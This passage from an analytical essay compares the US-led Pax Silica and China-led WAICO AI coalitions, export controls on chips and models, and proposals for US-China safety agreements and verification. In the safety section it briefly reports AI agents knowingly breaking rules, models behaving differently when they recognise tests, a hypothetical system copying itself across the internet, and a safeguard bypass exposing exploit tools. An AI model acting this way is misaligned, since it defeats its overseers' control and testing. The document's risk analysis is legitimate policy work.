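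Of the partnership's six members outside the OECD, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia joined WAICO, while Argentina, India and Singapore joined Pax Silica. Belonging to a club that selects members by their values therefore did not keep countries out of WAICO. The overlap is small because no OECD country joined WAICO, which Guey and colleagues would attribute to the countries' own choice. American pressure might also have played a part, but Reuters did not report the State Department's draft warning to partners until August, after the founding members had signed.

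Brazil's choice fits its stated policy of not depending on any single technological model. Serbia's is more surprising, because it hosted the Global Partnership's ministerial meeting in December 2024 and is a candidate to join the EU. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, told CEIAS that Serbia's membership "should be a wake-up call" for Europe. He fears that it lends early legitimacy to an organization built to normalize an alternative to rights-based AI governance. The legal consequences are more limited. Serbia would have to adopt EU law, including the AI Act, before joining the EU, and WAICO has no power to prevent that. If the two memberships conflicted, Serbia could leave WAICO with a year's notice.

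## The argument that both coalitions serve their leaders

Skeptics of both coalitions see each as a way for one powerful state to dominate others while claiming to help them. The United States and China expect to gain from the coalitions they lead, but the other members may gain too. A better test of domination is whether a member can disagree with the leader, or leave, without losing something it needs.

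### Two senses of hegemony

In one sense of the word, a hegemon supplies goods that other countries want and nobody else will provide. The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the classic account in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the Great Depression was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilize the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. A leader would have kept its market open to imports, lent abroad during the slump and supplied cash in a banking panic. The political scientist John Ikenberry explained in *After Victory* (2001) why weaker states might accept such a leader. He argued that powerful states win lasting cooperation by tying themselves to institutions that limit their own freedom of action and give others a voice.

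In the other sense, a hegemon uses other countries' dependence to control them. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the mechanism in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that banks use to send payment messages. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist funds after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. A state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies that run the hub.

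A country that supplies AI to others can be a hegemon in both senses, because it can usually withhold whatever it provides. Three questions help show which sense fits better: who makes the decisions, who can cut off supply, and how hard it is for a member to leave. The last question matters because a leader has a reason to treat members well if they can easily leave.

### The case against Washington

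The Chinese foreign ministry set out its charge of "technological hegemony" in a 2023 report, *US Hegemony and Its Perils*. Besides sanctions on Huawei, it cited American trade pressure on Japan's chipmakers in the 1980s. Japan was an American ally then and is now a founding member of Pax Silica, so the example suggests that even close partners may suffer once their companies compete too well. But American pressure was one of several causes of the Japanese industry's decline.

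Critics can make a stronger case from American policy. A buyer of the full package of technology offered under the AI Action Plan would depend on American companies at every level. The plan's threat of tariffs on partners that undercut American export controls would also shift onto them some of the burden of preserving an American lead. The Philippines has already refused some of Washington's terms for the industrial zone at New Clark City.

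Some scholars from developing countries object to dependence on foreign technology companies more generally. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that Western companies repeat colonial patterns when they control African digital infrastructure and crowd out local products. The same objection would apply to Chinese companies. In *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, an opinion article for the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, Shkurti Özdemir (2026) writes that the two groups recruit members from "different levels of the same supply chain", not from rival ideological camps. That should worry poorer members of either group, because a country that joins as a source of minerals or customers may never move beyond that role.

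### The case against Beijing

China's critics worry most about dependence that builds up gradually. In *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, a commentary from the Hudson Institute in Washington, Cronin and Lai argue that the more Chinese AI technology a country adopts, the harder it is to switch suppliers. A government might begin with a free model and a training course, then add Chinese cloud services, digital identity systems and payment platforms. As these systems become connected, replacing any one of them gets more expensive, and Beijing gains political leverage.

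Cronin and Lai's main example is Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO. Huawei dominates the country's 5G networks, and Alibaba and JD.com have invested heavily in its largest e-commerce platforms. Cronin and Lai also mention the Peruvian port of Chancay, where there are concerns about data collection and surveillance. COSCO, a Chinese state-owned shipping company, has a controlling stake in the port. An older and more specific allegation of spying concerns the African Union's headquarters, which China built. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers there had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. Chinese and African Union officials denied it.

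These examples show that China could gain leverage over its customers, but not that it has used any. Cronin and Lai also make a comparison with a "debt trap", which is weak because scholars have disputed the claim that China lends to seize assets. Their remedy resembles the problem, since they want an American program, AI Spark, to offer partners chips, cloud services, software, standards, training and financing, though they insist the aim is not to make anyone dependent on the United States. They expect several democratic allies to contribute, which would give buyers more choice of supplier, but any supplier that needed advanced American chips would still be subject to American export law.

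The Jamestown Foundation, another Washington think tank, published a history of the annual Shanghai conference at which China launched WAICO. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces how the conference changed from a showcase for domestic policy into a platform for China's global ambitions. President Xi sent a letter to the first conference in 2018 and spoke in person for the first time in 2026. American speakers had included Henry Kissinger, Elon Musk and, as late as 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, but none of them came in 2026. This history is good evidence that China wants to lead, but a country can seek leadership to provide public goods as well as to control others.

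The experts CEIAS consulted were more specific about what China gains. Caster thinks WAICO can make China's approach seem normal to its members, who may then promote it in more influential forums, without replacing existing bodies. Blablová expects WAICO to give China a lasting group of supporters for its positions at the UN and new openings for Chinese AI. She thinks norms may spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. García-Herrero describes the free models as a plan to make open weights the global default and take pricing power away from American companies. The plan also costs China money, since its companies can't charge much for models they give away.

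Graylin and colleagues describe two readings of WAICO. In the first, it is a rival to the UN that creates dependence on China. In the second, it provides training and computing power that the UN also wants poorer countries to have. Graylin thinks the first reading is right about China's intent and the second is right about what WAICO would do.

### What the leaders reply

Both governments answer that their partners joined freely because they expected to benefit. Chinese officials can point out that 28 other governments joined China in signing WAICO's agreement in July, that more have joined since, and that anyone can use the open-weight models without joining. American officials can say that countries want Pax Silica because American chips and models are the best available. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs American export controls, said the United States is committed to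 the worldwide adoption of its technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

Free consent is good evidence that governments expected to do better inside a coalition than outside it, but weaker evidence that the coalition made them better off. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber pointed out that powerful states can go ahead with a new arrangement on their own and so remove the status quo. Others then join because being left out would be worse, even if they would have preferred that the arrangement never existed. A country that fears losing access to chips may be in that position. Initial consent is also weak evidence about later years, when a member may depend much more on the leader.

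Open-weight models are the closest thing to a public good that companies in either coalition provide, because one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others and the developer can't exclude anyone once the weights are public. Suppliers of chips and online services can refuse particular customers.

### Who makes the decisions

Pax Silica's members have no votes, and the State Department decides whom to invite. On 15 November 2026 Singapore, one of the founders, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technologies. The same day, BIS released a new chip rule that, by its own account, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia,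 Brazil and Thailand. The rule also restores license requirements for groups of countries that have long included three other Pax Silica members: Kazakhstan, Qatar and the UAE. It took effect on 19 November, before the 60-day public comment period.

Companies with headquarters in the United States can qualify for an exemption in the five named countries. An American-owned data center in Singapore can therefore buy chips without the license that a Singaporean competitor needs. BIS cites the risk that chips will be diverted to China, and the prosecutions for smuggling servers give some basis for this concern. BIS can also still approve sales that require a license. Still, a founder of Pax Silica got the same treatment as Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, which are founding members of WAICO.

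Each WAICO member would have one vote, and China would have no veto. Members could use their votes to influence WAICO's programs and budget, but not Chinese export policy, because WAICO cannot override a member's laws. China's commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls on AI in October 2026, three months after the signing ceremony in Shanghai.

WAICO therefore does better on this test, at least on paper, once its treaty is in force. But in both coalitions the leader alone decides which chips and models other members may have. Those decisions will probably affect the members more than anything a council votes on.

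### Who can cut off supply

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreign users of a frontier model almost immediately. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not identify foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the department exempted some "trusted partners" for Mythos on 26 June and withdrew the license requirement for both models on 30 June. A week later, Mythos was still available only to selected American organizations, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking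 at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

Washington acted for reasons that had little to do with its partners. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that gave users access to tools for finding and exploiting software flaws. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem. The order is therefore poor evidence of a plan to control other countries, but it strongly suggests that they are exposed to US decisions, because it applied to foreign persons from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

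The order is also relevant to Farrell and Newman's point that a state needs suitable laws as well as a hub. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, but in June 2026 it treated remote access to a model as an export. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, also called the controls unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. American courts may therefore restrain such orders, but probably not within the first 18 days.

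The November rule extended American control over chips after their sale. Previously, Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips in other countries. Now exporters and owners need a license if they know the chips will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule covers later changes of use, so a Malaysian data center that already owns its chips may need American permission to take on a Chinese customer. Operators also have to find out who their customers' parent companies are, which lets Washington monitor the market as well as restrict it.

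The same rule removed the Biden administration's export classification for model weights, one of the standing US controls on models, even as the United States tightened its control over computing power.

China has begun to build similar powers. In the weeks before July 2026, its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, The Straits Times reported. The talks covered closed and open models, and officials feared that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* noted that such limits could make it harder for Beijing to present open models as a tool for poorer countries.

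On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its export control list. It would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Chan's Associated Press report, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026). It could also restrict exports of models with certain world-leading abilities or at least 2 trillion parameters, a size that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. The draft was not yet law, but companies already had to declare exports of the listed technologies, according to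 The Brussels Times' *China to heavily restrict AI export* (2026).

*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the draft controls the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts access over the internet. It therefore restricts the option that is more secure for foreign users. A government that runs a model on its own servers can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, while one that relies on a Chinese company's online service can suddenly lose access. If China applies the rules strictly, they will push customers toward online services. So far it seems to be applying them loosely. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) cites a report from a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had by 22 October completed the registration process for releasing models openly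 and licensing them abroad.

### How much independence open weights give

China's defenders can reply that nobody can withdraw open weights once people have downloaded them. This is true, and it is the best answer to the charge that China's free models are a trap. A ministry with its own copy of a model could keep using and adapting it for years to translate documents or sort medical records. American companies that sell only online access can't offer that security.

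However, a copy of an open model does not improve unless somebody updates it. Cronin and Lai cite a British government estimate that leading Chinese models were four or five months behind American ones in mid-2026, down from about nine months little more than a year earlier. With progress this fast, a model that is close to the frontier today could be far behind it in two years. That may not matter for translation, but it would for defending computer networks, since attackers will use newer models. If Beijing stopped open releases, users would keep the models they had but would have to look elsewhere for the next version.

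They would also need chips. Storing 2 trillion parameters at one byte each takes 2,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a user would need at least 25 of them just to hold the model. Compression would reduce that number, while serving many people at once would increase it. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia could download the largest Chinese models but would now need an American license to import the best chips for running them. Huawei sells an alternative, but its chips are about two generations behind. Chinese developers depend on American chips too. Graylin and colleagues report that these developers still train frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia chips through partners abroad. A country that cannot afford its own chips has to rent cloud services, and the cloud provider can cut it off even if the model is open.

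The United States therefore has more power to cut off access to AI than China does, and it has used that power more directly. China has used its control of minerals in a similar way, but its power over AI models is weaker as long as its companies keep publishing the weights. The October draft would give China more power over those models.

### What it costs to leave

Leaving either coalition is formally easy. A Pax Silica member could stop taking part, and a WAICO member only has to give a year's notice and pay what it owes. No member has yet left either group. A Pax Silica member might fear that the United States would retaliate by treating its license applications less favorably, but membership did not exempt Singapore from a new license requirement.

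Changing the technology is much harder than leaving the organization, and how much harder depends on the type of technology. Software developers can often replace one model with another by changing the connection and testing the results. Replacing chips is harder, and Graylin and colleagues found that part of the difficulty for Chinese developers switching to domestic chips is the engineering time needed to adapt their models to different hardware. Networks are harder still to replace. When the British government ordered telecommunications companies in July 2020 to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks, it gave them until the end of 2027. Poorer countries with fewer engineers would find this harder than Britain did, so the tech trap argument is stronger for networks and cloud services than for models.

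*How China Lends* (2021), by Anna Gelpern and colleagues, examined 100 contracts between Chinese state-owned lenders and governments in 24 countries. Many contained broad confidentiality clauses, and some terms on cancellation and early repayment could give the lender influence over the borrower's policies. A government should check for similar terms before it accepts a loan for a data center. However, the contracts covered infrastructure in general and predate WAICO, so they don't show what terms China will offer for AI.

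The two leaders differ less on this test than their critics suggest. A country that built its public services around American chips and cloud companies would also need years to replace them. Membership itself does not tie countries very tightly to either leader. A government can limit its dependence on both by owning its data, keeping copies of the models it uses and avoiding contracts that commit it to one supplier at every level.

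## The case for safety agreements that include both rivals

Even if Pax Silica or WAICO worked perfectly, one of the two countries that build the strongest models would remain outside its rules. Supporters of agreements between the rivals think this gap matters most for three dangers: loss of human control over advanced AI, catastrophic misuse, and a military crisis that AI starts or makes worse.

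*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons why excluding a rival does not protect an alliance from these dangers. A system that escaped its developers could copy itself over the internet to computers anywhere. When several developers each decide what is safe, the least cautious one sets the risk for everybody. A terrorist who wanted help with a biological weapon could turn to whichever model had the weakest safeguards. In a military crisis, each government would have to guess what the other's AI could do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. One side might also fear that the other would soon be able to find its submarines and disable its nuclear deterrent. An agreement among allies would do little to correct such mistakes.

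### Tegmark's argument that nobody can win the race

The physicist Max Tegmark gave this view its best-known defense in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which attacks Amodei's entente strategy. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. He argues that the race to AGI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line, rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. His reason is that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, it matters little whether the uncontrollable system is built in the United States or China, and a 12-month lead would only bring the disaster 12 months sooner.

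Tegmark's evidence was that AI companies spent far less on control than on making their systems more capable. He added that most work on "alignment" (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) only trained models not to say harmful things. Rendall and colleagues cite newer evidence from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them, and from research showing that frontier models can often recognize a test and sometimes behave differently as a result. These findings show that developers can't fully control today's systems. Tegmark's argument depends on the stronger claim that they still won't be able to when AGI arrives, which nobody can demonstrate in advance.

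Advocates of the entente accept that loss of control is possible. One commenter on the essay suggested that the real disagreement is over how this risk compares with the risk of lasting authoritarian rule. The commenter noted that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that he puts the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody intervenes. Racing could make sense if the chances are close to these and the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who thinks loss of control is more likely than permanent authoritarianism would reach the opposite conclusion.

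Tegmark's claim that nobody can win therefore holds only if loss of control is close to certain. A weaker version holds at lower probabilities. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing adds to the risk because it leaves less time for alignment research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for Americans and Chinese to cooperate on safety. The researcher Katja Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a country that cares only about itself.

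### How talk of a race could start one

Tegmark also wrote that a Western race would make a Chinese one virtually certain. Whether it would depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, examined the evidence in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) and argued that the United States and China were not yet really racing. He wrote, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

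Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* describes how the story of an AI arms race could come true. American companies aim their warnings at Washington, but Chinese leaders hear them too. If those leaders come to believe that the country in second place will be permanently at the other's mercy, they have a reason to start racing.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also has not moved to centralize the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require. According to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", but one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

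Talk of a race may also weaken Chinese supporters of safety rules. The American AI Action Plan came out around the time of the 2025 conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that the plan's opening line, which describes a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China.

This is good evidence against a Chinese crash program as of early 2026, though published plans can't rule out a secret one. It is weaker evidence about ambitions. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, and these companies may spend less than their American rivals because they have fewer chips and less capital. Gentler language about China might not slow American developers much, since they also compete with one another.

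Ó hÉigeartaigh's findings suggest that a treaty would be harder to reach in one respect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his warning that the lack of a shared understanding of the stakes is likely to undermine stable international agreements. A government that thinks of AI as something like electricity has little reason to race to superintelligence, but it has just as little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centers to prevent its development.

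### A direct agreement between Washington and Beijing

The United States or China could propose a direct agreement. The easiest promises are those neither side would gain much by breaking. The blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, suggests crisis hotlines, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, common tests for specific catastrophic capabilities, and limited access to civilian data centers that each side has declared. Friedman criticizes more ambitious treaties, so his support suggests that these measures could appeal to people who don't favor such treaties. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and set up a channel for incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

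Rendall and colleagues think a country could also go first by publishing what it learns about alignment, since nobody gains when a rival loses control of its AI. As a precedent, they cite the United States sharing information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But companies may not want to give away the methods that make a model follow instructions, because those methods also make it a better product.

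Some of these promises would be easy to check, and others nearly impossible. A hotline is easy to check because each side can see whether the other answers. Shared tests require access to the other side's models or trust in its results. But no government is likely to let a rival inspect its nuclear command system to confirm that a human decides on a launch. Narrow agreements could prevent some accidents and misunderstandings, but they would not stop a developer from training a system that nobody can control.

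A much more ambitious proposal for preventing that is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 also called Plan A. The project presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an American president moves first and proposes a deal with three main parts:

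1. The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and make.
2. They locate existing chips by looking for large data centers, which are hard to hide, and by tracing the rest through customer records.
3. They move almost all the chips to licensed data centers, where each country's inspectors can monitor what the other's developers are doing.

Companies would go on training models there, up to a limit on capability that both governments would raise at the same pace.

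The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country with a million chips could therefore hide 15,000, more than seven times the roughly 2,000 that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model in 2024. The project calculates that a hidden program using the missing 1.5% would still need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The plan has a time limit partly for this reason and partly because better algorithms may eventually let developers train dangerous models on hardware too common to track. Alexander notes that arms control agreements also tend to break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.

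*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a draft treaty that relies less on joint control. Each country would run its own verification, using satellites and other intelligence as well as inspections. Each would promise not to interfere with the other's monitoring, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their treaty on missile defenses.

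### Starting with a smaller group

Tegmark's alternative in *The Hopium Wars* begins with each government adopting AI safety standards to protect its own people, as governments already do with drugs and aircraft. This step would not require a treaty. Companies could freely sell "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, if it met the standards. They could not deploy AGI until they could provide quantitative guarantees comparable to those in Tegmark's examples, such as the requirement that jet engines have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. The rules would also cover the development of systems that might prove uncontrollable.

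National regulators would do the checking. Tegmark expects them to align their rules later so that companies can export more easily. Finally, the United States and China would jointly press other countries to follow.

A group of willing governments could agree on safety tests, accept one another's results and keep untested models out of their markets. Any other country could join by adopting the tests. Developers would find the rules of a large common market harder to ignore than those of one country. China called for mutual recognition of safety assessments in its 2025 Action Plan, so it might find such a group easier to join than one with political conditions. But the group could not use market access to control models that China uses only at home or in its armed forces, and market restrictions are a poor way to stop people from downloading open weights. If both China and the United States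 stayed out, the group's rules would cover few of the leading developers.

Beijing might see even a purely technical group as hostile, especially if its members were also restricting China's access to chips. Amodei's June 2026 proposal has this problem, because the same coalition would coordinate safety rules and deny adversaries access to its supply chains. Even if its members said the two policies had different purposes, Chinese officials would find it hard to tell whether a test was meant to exclude dangerous models or Chinese ones. They would have more reason to trust the tests if the group published its criteria and let Chinese experts help write them. Rendall and colleagues recommend a similar first step, bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety.

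### Compliance and verification

Many American officials doubt that China would keep to any limits. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected to Amodei's proposals for regulation because China "will not adopt the same constraints", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). This objection is stronger against rules that bind only American companies than against an agreement that binds both countries.

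China has reasons to doubt American compliance too. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, less than three years after agreeing to it. The legal publication Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

How much verification an agreement needs depends partly on whether the two governments believe AGI can be controlled. If both were certain that nobody could control it, neither would want to cheat by building it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the leading countries' incentives would favor cooperation if they understood the risks of a race. But a government that thought it could control AGI when others could not would still be tempted to build it, and its rival would want proof that it was complying.

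That proof is not yet available for a large agreement. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project itself concedes that many essential systems do not exist, and that core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Alexander expects the data center technology to take one or two years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes AI verification as a new field and proposes a way to gather raw evidence of how a group of chips is being used. Inspectors would still need other methods to interpret that evidence.

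Technical progress may not remove the hardest obstacles to verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of chip tracking and other checks, assesses only their technical feasibility, setting aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and does not cover consumer chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* reports that skeptics argue countries would refuse any monitoring that might leak trade secrets, and that even some groups in favor of a slowdown consider one unworkable for now. Limits on research would be even harder to check, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that studying the problem could help evaders. The difficulty of verification is therefore a strong objection to a general slowdown, but a weak one to a hotline or an exchange of safety research.

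Another worry is that talks would only give the country that is behind time to catch up. Alexander writes that an enforced tie would favor China because it is losing the race, and that this is one reason it might agree to Plan A. It is also a good reason for Washington to refuse. Friedman argues that a deal that let Chinese firms catch up would be unacceptable in Washington, while one that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Better monitoring would not solve this problem, because the two governments would disagree about the terms rather than about cheating.

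In a reply to the critical review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of Plan A's authors said that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. But both governments have to want an agreement at the same time, which is most likely when each fears that it might lose.

The same review objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes over what developers may do, apart from bargaining and the rivals' threat to destroy each other's computing power. The author replied that even this would be a significant improvement on the present. Friedman reports that the plan's authors individually give it only a 3–15% chance of happening, and that they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

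An agreement between the two powers could also alienate other countries. Under Plan A, those countries would be little more than observers, though they would get access to the models and a share of the wealth. The plan would ban new advanced open-weight models, which are among the most useful things China now offers WAICO members. The author who answered the review said the plan would still work without the ban. Governments that joined WAICO for a say in the rules would probably also object to Tegmark's proposal, because it ends with Washington and Beijing "jointly strong-arming" the rest of the world.

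### Whether the lead or the agreement should come first

Many supporters of a democratic coalition also want an agreement with China eventually. Aschenbrenner's plan ends with an international safety regime. Anthropic wants a larger American lead, but it has also set conditions for a meaningful slowdown or pause. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, leading labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Fudan University concludes that such a pause would need both the United States and China.

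A post on the Noahpinion blog, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, combines the two approaches. It recommends extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, while developing verification technology and keeping cooperation possible. Tegmark could accept the last two without accepting the first.

Coalition supporters want democracies to gain a lead in AI before negotiating a safety agreement, so that they can bargain from strength. Critics want the agreement first, because they expect the pursuit of a lead to set off the race that the agreement is supposed to prevent.

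Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive attack by China. They also doubt that Washington would then prioritize safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment.

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a lead can reduce the danger of losing control of AI by using part of that lead for extra work on alignment. But a one-year lead provides at most one extra year. If alignment takes five years, the United States would still need China to wait, and would have to ask after years of trying to hold it back.

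## Whether the coalitions deepen the rivalry

Critics of Pax Silica and WAICO blame them for dividing the world over AI. They argue that the United States and China each see the other's coalition as a threat, and that countries that would have worked with both now have to choose. Others think the coalitions only reflect a division that chip controls and military competition had already produced. If the critics are right, the two powers could ease their rivalry by welcoming countries that join both coalitions. Otherwise, this would help those countries but change little between the United States and China.

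### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950, steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen even if neither side wants a conflict. Each can see what the other can do but not what it intends, so it prepares for the worst, and the other side takes those preparations as proof of hostility.

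Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when the means of defense look the same as the means of attack. AI fits the second condition well. The same chips can train a medical model or a military one, and a coalition that protects its members' supply of minerals looks much like one that is preparing to cut off someone else's. Whether AI favors attackers is less clear, since both attackers and defenders can use it to find flaws in software. But a government that believes, as Aschenbrenner does, that a short lead will be decisive will act as if AI favors attackers.

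The United States and China have made several moves and countermoves of this kind, and each could describe all its own as defensive. The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, partly because the chips have military uses. In August 2023 China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. China tightened its controls on minerals further during the tariff war of 2025, and that December the United States launched a coalition to find other suppliers.

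However, this idea explains only conflicts between states that mainly want safety. If either government wants dominance for its own sake, the other is right to be afraid, and reassurance would not help much.

### Cause or record

Neither coalition can have started the rivalry, which rules out the simplest version of the critics' claim. The chip controls came more than three years before Pax Silica and almost four years before countries signed the WAICO agreement. Either coalition could still have made the rivalry worse, because later steps in an escalation also do damage.

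To show that the coalitions deepen the rivalry, critics would need to identify a change caused by a coalition rather than by the older dispute between the United States and China. For example, one government might retaliate against the other's coalition, or a new member might drop a supplier that similar countries outside the coalition kept. So far there is little evidence of either. China proposed export controls on AI ten months after Pax Silica began, but its officials had been discussing limits since the summer because they feared an American model, Mythos. In November the United States imposed the same chip license requirement on Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, as on three members of WAICO.

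Relations between the two leaders have not closely tracked the coalitions' activity either. A photograph in Fortune shows President Trump visiting President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, five months after Pax Silica began. In September, a month after the American draft letter became public, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks. Both events would be unlikely if the coalitions were a main cause of the hostility, though a year is a short time to judge.

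The coalitions may do more to divide other countries from one another. The best test of that is Kazakhstan.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, according to Radio Azattyk's *Pax Silica или WAICO*. Three weeks later Zhaslan Madiyev, the minister who had gone to Washington for the occasion, traveled to Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO. The government did this openly. President Tokayev stood at Xi's right for the group photograph in Shanghai, opened his speech in Mandarin and spoke before two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI.

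Kazakhstan has a seat in the Shanghai body but relies on American technology. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the government had to wait for an American export license. The "data center valley" planned for the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz would have 100,000 processors, some of them Nvidia's. The two main Kazakh-language models are adapted from open-weight models made by the American company Meta. China also supplies parts of several layers of the country's AI stack, according to RUSI.

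But the United States also needs Kazakhstan. The country mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada. A Kazakh mining company also plans to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year. *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026), the source of these figures, links the decision to join both groups to the country's "multi-vector" foreign policy, its long-standing practice of keeping useful ties with competing powers.

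### The draft letter

The State Department addressed its draft warning, which Reuters reported on 14 August, to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Officials urged governments to "choose deliberately" and wrote that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition if they sign*. The draft did not mention China. About ten of the 35 had not joined Pax Silica, judging by ITIF's count of 25 members that month, so they risked being refused membership rather than expelled.

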